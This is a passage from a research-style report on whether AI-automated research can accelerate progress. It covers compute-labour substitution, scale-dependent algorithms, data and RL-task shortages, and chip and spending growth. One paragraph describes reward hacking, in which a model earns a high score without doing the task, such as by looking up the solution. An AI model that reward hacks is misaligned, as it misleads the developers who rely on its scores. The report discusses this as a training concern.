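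Davidson also points out that applying economists' estimates of ρ to automated research requires a large extrapolation. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. Their data also reflect extra workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median.

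That guess is above the 5.7-fold ceiling. If it is roughly right, either ρ is higher than −0.4 or the function treats ability wrongly. The function counts a brilliant researcher as several ordinary ones, so brilliant researchers can't raise the ceiling. But a researcher with better judgement may learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as more compute. If experiments became twice as informative, the ceiling would double. The guesses of eight people are weak evidence about the size of this effect, but the effect is a good reason not to apply factory estimates directly.

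Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A critic could answer that only near-frontier experiments are informative enough, and that a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

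This reply has two weaknesses. The number of researchers rose steeply over the same period, which may have made up for the missing experiments. The evidence below also suggests that some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from using existing methods in larger training runs. In that case, measured progress could have stayed fast while researchers made fewer discoveries.

Finally, Davidson thinks the shortage could fade as companies adapt. Over long periods, whole economies behave as though the elasticity were close to 1. He cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that businesses can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Fast-thinking AI researchers might make this adjustment in days or weeks. They would also need only one route to better AI that avoids experiments that use a lot of compute, such as improving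 the scaffolding around models or extrapolating from small tests.

But a company that switched to small experiments would have to check that their results held in large training runs, which can take months. And although an elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, with labour's weight at one third, progress on fixed compute would still slow down unless *r* exceeded 3, which is higher than nearly all published estimates.

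Davidson tentatively credits Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with a more extreme argument. Unlimited AI researchers could work out a neural network's calculations in their heads, much as people could in principle do them with an abacus, and so run any experiment without experimental compute. Labour can therefore replace compute completely in principle, which contradicts any production function with a ceiling.

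But AI researchers run on chips themselves. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, and it would need at least one token to multiply two numbers mentally. The same chips could have done 200 billion calculations directly. Even a tiny training run of 10^16 operations would take more than 10^27 if AI systems worked through it mentally, which is comparable to or larger than the biggest training runs today. Davidson agrees that doing the training calculations this way isn't feasible in practice. Greenblatt's argument shows that the production function must fail for an infinite workforce, but it gives no reason to think that ρ is close to 0 for any workforce a company could run.

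Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He expects a shortage of experiments to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table above, it could matter sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only tenfold if ρ is −0.2.

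### Improvements that grow with the training run

Even unlimited experiments wouldn't help if the resulting methods needed larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues came across this possibility while investigating which innovations had made pretraining more efficient. An earlier study, led by Anson Ho, had estimated that pretraining methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

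The researchers began with *ablations*, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested several standard parts of the transformer and its training, including how the network represents the order of words and which optimiser adjusts its parameters. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In small training runs, a modern transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and estimates that multiply their gains will be too high.

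Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test well: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token. The total came to about 76-fold, still short of 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

They also trained both kinds of network at many sizes. The LSTM's reducible loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.067, and the modern transformer's in proportion to compute^−0.093. These exponents imply that the transformer's compute advantage becomes about 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in its compute. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the smaller improvements together saved a similar proportion of compute at every size tested.

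The other change whose gain depended on scale was the move from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between model size and training text to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it. They got a gain of 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. Kaplan's advice was nearly as good as Chinchilla's at the scales where he had tested it, and wasted a lot of compute only when developers followed it in much larger runs.

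The table shows their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, for a training run of about 10^22 operations. The gains multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | 12% |
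| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that depends on scale. In a run of 10^16 operations, by contrast, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring over ten years.

The true scale-dependent share may be higher than 88%. Most of the last row is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as independent of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. The studies disagree considerably about its size, but counting even the original twofold gain as scale-dependent would raise the share to about 97%.

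The 3,360-fold total is much less certain than the general pattern. The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so even the largest was less than 1/2,000 the size of Chinchilla. The reconstruction extrapolates from their results across nearly five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the fit fixed at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total throughout that range.

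Tuning could also have affected the comparison, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. A better training recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. No one checked which developers followed Kaplan's advice, either. But the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, so that increase doesn't rely on extrapolating to larger models.

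The study stops in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Forethought thinks this method probably depends on scale as well. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at much lower performance than larger models trained for longer. But no measurement comparable to the pretraining one exists for reinforcement learning, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

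### Why one efficiency multiplier isn't enough

If an improvement's gain depends on the size of the training run, effective compute can't be calculated with a single number for algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple models, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute:

C = A·T

C = min(A, T)·T

Better algorithms always help in the first, but in the second, which is meant as an extreme case, they help only until *A* reaches *T*. Capability then stays at *T*² until the company can afford a larger training run. The units in the table are arbitrary.

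| *T* | *A* | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, automated researchers have made algorithms ten times better on the same chips. The first model gives a tenfold gain in capability and the second gives none. When training compute then grows tenfold, the second model gives a 100-fold gain all at once, matching the first model's total. In the second model, a company whose algorithms were ahead of its chips in this way would see capability grow faster than its compute. If its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, its capability would grow about 20-fold a year until *T* overtook *A*.

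Real improvements probably fall between the two models. The transformer, for instance, was already much better than the LSTM in small runs. But improvements close to the second model would make it hard to separate the effects of compute from those of research. Developers could see large gains for years by using an old discovery at larger and larger scales, and analysts would record those gains as algorithmic progress.

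Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains can depend heavily on the method used for comparison. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built with the same methods. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs of equal performance, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers, assuming that mixture-of-experts always gives a twofold gain. Measurements against an old method can therefore show rapid progress even when there have been no recent discoveries.

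This affects estimates of the returns to research, which measure output by the growth of algorithmic efficiency. For pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If research effort grew threefold a year, as they assume, those rates would imply an *r* of about 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 at small scale. Neither figure describes a leading company whose compute has stopped growing. The small-scale figure doesn't apply because the company's training runs would still be very large, and the frontier figure is too high because part of it comes from growth in compute.

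Scale-dependent improvements would also make experiments require more compute. A team that tested Chinchilla's balance at 10^20 operations would have seen a gain of about 20%, which a slightly better choice of training settings could have hidden. Some methods might even look worse in small tests and better in large ones. To find such methods, researchers need to scale up their experiments along with the training runs. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which labour can't replace experiments, assumes this. The two shortages may therefore occur together.

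### Whether researchers would look for other algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues offer a reply in defense of software-only acceleration. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that suited small runs, and no way to test methods that needed far more compute than they had. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would have different incentives, and could look for algorithms that make better use of the training runs those chips allow, as university researchers already do to some extent.

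If so, research on fixed compute could achieve more than the historical record suggests, though it isn't clear how much more. University researchers have worked with small budgets throughout, so some people were already looking for methods that suited small training runs, yet the total gain at that scale was only about 20-fold in roughly a decade. But the best-funded teams were mostly working on larger models, and an automated workforce of millions could search much more thoroughly than universities have.

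Forethought notes that scale-dependence could also be a reason to expect more progress from research on fixed compute. Larger training runs may make possible groups of improvements that don't exist at smaller scales. A company that stopped adding chips today would have had little time to explore the improvements available at its current scale, and there might be many of them. Discoveries from smaller runs are a poor guide to how many remain, so progress on fixed compute could be faster or slower than those discoveries suggest.

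A growing supply of chips makes better algorithms easier to find. Some improvements help more at larger scale, so their advantage becomes easier to notice as training runs grow, even for researchers with ordinary judgement. In Forethought's example, a transformer built so badly that it gets only a tenth of the usual benefit would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. Automated researchers who are mediocre at choosing experiments could therefore do better with growing compute than with a fixed stock.

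The NanoGPT contest described earlier is a small example of research under a fixed limit, since participants have to improve the training of one small model. People kept getting results at budgets where METR's agents had stalled, so useful algorithms for small training runs evidently remained to be found. The agents couldn't find them by searching for longer.

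## Whether data becomes the limit

A larger training run usually needs more text as well as more chips. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that text on the web grows about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold. If companies use up the text, adding chips will improve models less than the scaling laws predict, unless models learn more from the same text or companies find something else to train on.

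### When only the model grows

In the Chinchilla formula, adding compute without adding text can reduce only the part of the loss caused by the model's limited size. When model size and text are optimally balanced, limited text accounts for about 55% of the reducible loss under the original constants, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the other 45%. A company that could also add text would achieve the same reduction with about 50 times as much compute.

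The table starts from Chinchilla's compute budget and compares the two cases.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss if text grows too | Reducible loss if text is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.154 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.142 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.132 |

The shortage of text takes effect gradually. If the amount of text stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute still achieves more than 80% of what it would if the text grew too, but the third tenfold increase achieves only about 33%.

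Real training runs can do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes that a larger model never hurts. A model with too many parameters for its text can *overfit*, which means it starts memorising the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with ordinary settings, the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

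To avoid this, companies increase text and model size together. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, use Chinchilla's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute, *C*, is about 6 times parameters times tokens, the best amount of text, *D*, is

D = √(20·C / 6)

Training with four times the compute requires twice the text, so if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, text has to grow about 2.1-fold. The datasets used to train notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

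### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of text from the size of Google's index, assuming about 250 billion web pages, about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think a developer could use only 10–40% of this without making the model worse, but that training on the good text several times would have the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. Together, these adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

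The largest datasets with published sizes in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. On past trends, a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4.

These figures come from a 2024 revision. The original 2022 paper had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, according to Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text*. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains that the date moved because carefully filtered web text proved more useful than expected and models could learn from the same text more than once. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, still mentions the revised range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

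The date also depends on how companies train. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large model of equal ability, so companies often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using five times as many would bring exhaustion forward by a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts leading models at up to 100 times the 20-token ratio. At 100 times, a training run needs ten times as much text for the same compute, and the stock lasts only until runs reach about 5 × 10^26 operations, ten times the estimate for GPT-4. Some companies may already be close to that scale.

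Finding more text wouldn't delay exhaustion for long, because demand grows exponentially. At 2.4-fold growth a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social media platforms would delay it by about a year and a half. But this would violate people's privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million full-time typists could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

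### Learning more from the same text

The easiest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for losing as much as 75% of a text dataset. Each further pass adds less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and they regard the upper end as impractical.

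Kim and colleagues asked how much further a developer could get with fixed text and unlimited compute. Too many passes eventually made their models worse, whereas Muennighoff's formula assumes that another pass always helps a little. They then tried stronger *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this and other settings tuned, larger models always did better, and loss followed

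L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. On this formula, a model with 300 million parameters is 0.17 above the floor of 3.43, and one with 1.4 billion is 0.04 above it. One with 14 billion would be less than 0.004 above it, so making the model any larger would achieve almost nothing.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor. The average of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the best the formula predicts for a single model of any size. Larger groups and better settings lowered the floor to 3.27. Combining larger models with larger groups lowered it again, to a level the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. Running a group of models takes more compute than running one, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

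A 5.17-fold saving equals a little under two years of dataset growth at the historical rate. The gain is one-off, but it adds to the gain from repetition, because the ordinary recipe already included repeated passes. The main uncertainty is whether the saving holds for much larger datasets. The team worked mostly with 200 million tokens, about 1/75,000 of the largest published datasets, and extrapolated from somewhat larger datasets than their usual one to predict that the saving would persist. In an encouraging test on specialised text, a later stage of training on mathematics, their method got better results from 4 billion tokens than the default recipe got from 73 billion.

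Further discoveries could reduce the need for text even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress is *data-augmenting*, meaning it has the same effect as adding data. If better methods make each token worth *a* times as much, we can replace *D* with *a*·*D* in the Chinchilla formula, and the best amount of raw text becomes roughly proportional to √(C/a). If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and *a* grows 2.5-fold, companies need only about 1.3 times as much text each year instead of 2.1 times. If *a* grows as fast as compute, the amount of text they need doesn't grow.

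A text shortage therefore threatens automated research much less than it threatens larger training runs with unchanged methods. In the earlier example, automated researchers raised algorithmic efficiency 23-fold a year while compute grew 3.3-fold. If half of that efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, were data-augmenting, *a* would grow 4.8-fold a year and the need for raw text would fall. But the example assumed that data would not limit research.

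### Text written by models

AI systems can also write training text in large quantities. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI generates 10 trillion tokens a day, and at that rate one company could match the effective stock of human text in 40 days. But a model may learn little from text written by a model like itself.

Models may get worse when they are trained on text generated by other models. In a 2024 review, Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. The text became more uniform and less realistic, as each generation lost some information about how people write. Mixing in human text and using more varied data reduced the problem. The reviewers called the evidence mixed.

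Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. If it makes ten independent attempts at each, it will solve about 65% of them at least once. Keeping only the correct solutions gives a training set of right answers to problems that the model usually gets wrong. Without the checker, 90% of the solutions would be wrong. DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play board games against itself, where the rules determine who wins, and trained AlphaGeometry entirely on synthetic geometry problems.

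But unchecked output isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues trained a new model to imitate an existing one of the same design, and the new model had a lower loss than its teacher. They did only one round of imitation, though, while the damage in the earlier experiments built up over several. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says AI companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but calls for experiments on whether training on rewrites of a small, high-quality dataset works better than training on the original several times.

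### Better methods or better data

Measures of algorithmic efficiency usually count better data as a better method, which weakens the case for data-augmenting progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer for this reason. If most of the gains came from better data, past progress doesn't show that models can keep learning more from the same data.

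Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from his experience in the field that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of this gain to larger datasets, and above all to data that better matches the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

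Millidge thinks companies have moved from free data to data they pay for, as they hire doctors and other specialists to write questions and show their reasoning. This made him expect advanced AI somewhat later, because a system that needs experts to cover each skill in detail seems to lack something basic about learning. He says he has no detailed evidence, and he accepts that reinforcement learning (RL) was a real algorithmic advance, though it too depended on data. He suggested a test in which researchers train old and new designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

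*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small test of how much newer datasets and newer training recipes each reduce the compute a model needs. The researchers took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing only the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while replacing only the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

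Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are too noisy for the exact split to mean much. The test's small scale is a bigger problem. A small model benefits a lot from careful filtering because it can't absorb much, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some design changes also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a small test can't detect. The result supports Millidge for small models but doesn't settle the question for the largest ones.

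Nearly all the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same collection of web pages. Selection can't keep improving forever, because a developer will eventually have found the good text. Cunningham and colleagues similarly describe filtering as probably a one-time boost. Until then, automation could make filtering improve much faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that an automated researcher can test a filter by training a model on the text it selects. If much of what people call algorithmic progress consists of such work, automating research would bring faster gains at first but use them up sooner.

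### When the scarce input is a task

RL moves the shortage from text to tasks. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI companies and the startups that supply them, each task needs an *environment* for the model to work in, such as a copy of a travel website or a folder of code with a failing test. It also needs an instruction and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, that scores the result. Pretraining could use text that people had already written for other purposes, but somebody has to build most environments.

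*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that scaling reinforcement learning to the compute of the largest pretraining runs would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years to do, roughly the labour that went into a product like Windows Server 2008. The estimate starts from DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person about six years of continuous work. Matching the largest pretraining runs would take about a thousand times as much compute, which, if used in the same way, would require about 6,000 years of tasks. The paper rounds this up to 10,000.

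In this estimate, the task time needed grows in proportion to compute, while the pretraining text needed grows only with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore needs ten times as much task time but only about three times as much text. Companies could get more from each task by having the model attempt it more often, but Barnett and colleagues say there is little evidence on how far that can go.

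A model also needs new, harder tasks as it improves, because it learns less from tasks it usually completes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, though it may support hundreds of tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which would pay for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on each task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to build.

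The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, rather than money. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. Fixing the grader to prevent this takes many attempts. The startups can find experts to write tasks, but checking the experts' work gets harder as the number of tasks grows.

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) say they think AI mainly lacks richer training environments. Current models do well on the narrow tasks they trained on and poorly on others, which they attribute to data rather than algorithms. They compare this to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, which would have failed with any amount of compute. They expect models to develop general skills as environments become more varied, as language models did when trained on much more text. Eventually,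 models could learn from their successes and failures at real work.

The three founded Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Companies' willingness to pay for environments supports their claim that tasks are scarce, but it's weaker evidence that enough tasks would produce general skill. No published experiment has tested that second claim at the scale they propose.

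Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) accepts that environments matter but doubts that better ones would push progress above its existing trend. Companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes those improvements. By this argument, progress needs a steady supply of better environments just to keep its present pace. If the supply stalled, added RL compute would achieve less.

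### Whether AI can build its own tasks

One way to get tasks easily is to start from existing software. In the *replication training* that Barnett and colleagues propose, a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The original supplies the correct answers, but thorough tests are still hard to write. They expect this training to teach precision and persistence over long projects, but doubt that it would teach high-level management or planning outside software.

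AI already does some of the work of building tasks. Mechanize says it partly automates task creation, and its engineers mostly direct AI systems instead of writing code themselves. According to the Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*, Alibaba's SWE-Universe project (2026) built almost a million coding environments whose results a program can check. If each task took a person an hour, they would amount to about 114 years of continuous work, far short of 10,000 years, so companies need longer tasks as well as more of them.

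*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a trade-off among several 2026 methods for creating training environments. Environments built from real websites or databases are more realistic, but the amount of suitable material limits how many can be made. A model can invent almost any number of environments from short descriptions, but these are less certain to resemble real work. A company with plenty of chips could therefore use compute to create training tasks, though they may not be the tasks it most needs.

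In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build good new kinds of environment mostly by itself, and expected AI to reach that in perhaps three years. Horizons have grown faster since. If the latest models have 50% horizons of about 40 hours, and their 80% horizons are 0.09 to 0.22 times as long, as in the three older models compared earlier, 80% horizons would reach 24 hours in another five to ten months at the recent rate. Redwood Research expects the benefit to arrive gradually, because AI that can't yet build an environment alone can still help people build one.

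The length of the task may not be the main difficulty, though. Designing useful evaluations is a job much like building environments, and models that could already finish some week-long tasks failed at it for METR. AI systems can evidently produce coding environments in bulk where tests already exist, but most of the missing environments require a different skill, inventing a good test of something nobody has learned to measure.

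### Checkable work and everything else

More compute can make up for much of the missing data in work that a program can check, such as much of mathematics, programming and games, because more attempts produce more correct solutions to train on.

Other work can't be checked quickly. Erdil and colleagues point out that software can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, or fail to do what a customer wanted but described only vaguely. Judging that takes an expert's time or months of use. Villalobos and colleagues think models will eventually have to learn from users, sensors or real experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. More chips don't make customers respond sooner or physical experiments finish faster.

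Cunningham and colleagues include this difference in their model of AI progress. *Narrow* capabilities help improve algorithms, and *broad* capabilities are useful in the wider economy. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve ever faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

If *e* is the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, then

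g_broad = e · g_A

where g_broad is the growth rate of broad capability and g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability speeds up only if g_A rises proportionally faster than *e* falls. Suppose automated research doubles g_A, but each improvement now helps with broad tasks only half as much as before, because those tasks lack data. Broad capability then keeps growing at its old rate, however impressive the progress in algorithms looks. If g_A doubles and *e* falls by only a quarter, broad capability grows 1.5 times as fast.

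Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They describe a possible world with solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. Faster progress could spread to more kinds of work, since companies are already building training environments for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. More revenue lets these companies pay for more data, and wider use of AI generates more of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the data used after pretraining to be easier to expand than web text, and AI could help produce it.

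They also warn that the clean separation is a strong simplification. AI research itself falls on both sides, since faster training is easy to measure and a good research direction is hard to recognise. Automated researchers might therefore keep improving existing methods without finding the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. In that case, the shortage of data for broad skills would slow AI research too. But a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores might also discover an algorithm that can learn new kinds of work from very few examples, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

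## How fast compute itself can keep growing

More data and better training tasks only help a company that has the chips to use them. Once AI does the research, the growth rate of compute also sets the long-run pace of progress. The supply of chips has grown very fast since 2022, partly because companies have spent far more on them each year. Spending can't keep rising at that rate for long unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

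### The world's chips, one company's chips and one training run

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

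More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of findings updated to November 2026, says the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Sales add to the existing stock, so slower sales growth takes time to affect the total. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. In the earlier worked example of automated research, slowing compute growth from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year would cut the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 23-fold to about 12-fold a year.

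The leading companies' compute and their largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| New capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute | 2023–2025 | About 4-fold |
| Largest language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5-fold (4 to 6) |

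The data-centre and training-run rows both come from Epoch AI, which finds that the data-centre record has doubled every seven months. The training-run figure is from Epoch AI's summary of its research and is at the top of the four- to fivefold range for the longer period since 2010.

### How a run can outgrow the supply

Five factors determine the compute in a training run: the world's stock of chips, the company's share of that stock, the share of its chips the company uses for the run, how long the run lasts, and how busy the chips are. Only the stock can keep growing indefinitely. Neither share can pass 100%, and much longer runs would delay the next model. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the stock only while the other factors are still rising.

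The performance of AI supercomputers has also grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, growing about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that explains a little under 60% of fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The rest has to come from changes such as longer runs and better use of the chips.

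Training runs still have some room to grow on existing chips. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice, the chips operating around the world at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents, could have done 75 such runs in three months. OpenAI's 1.7 million could have done about eight.

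If a company's compute grew 2.6-fold a year and the compute used in its largest training run grew fivefold, that run would go from using an eighth of the company's compute to using half in about two years. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, similarly expected that companies could keep up fivefold growth a year for another one to two years by putting a larger share of their compute into training.

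A company can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 more H100s without adding to the world's stock of chips.

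Epoch AI illustrates how long companies can expand their compute faster than the world's stock grows. If two companies together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, they will reach that share in a little over three years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

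### Spending

AI developers still plan to expand their compute very quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI internally forecasts that its data centre capacity will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. xAI aims to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

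The *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest cloud data centres (such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft), do most of the building. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and they have told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

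The table shows where different rates of growth would lead. It assumes that spending on compute starts at 1% of world output, that world output stays constant, and that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, in line with the historical trend.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new compute | Share of world output after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 1% | 1% |
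| 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 5% | 14% |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 8% | 32% |
| 3.1-fold | 4-fold | 30% | More than all of it |

Companies did better than this in 2025, when hyperscalers' spending rose 70% and new compute grew 2.7-fold. But even if they keep getting that much compute for their money, the growth in the 1.7-fold row can't continue for more than a few years in an economy of ordinary size.

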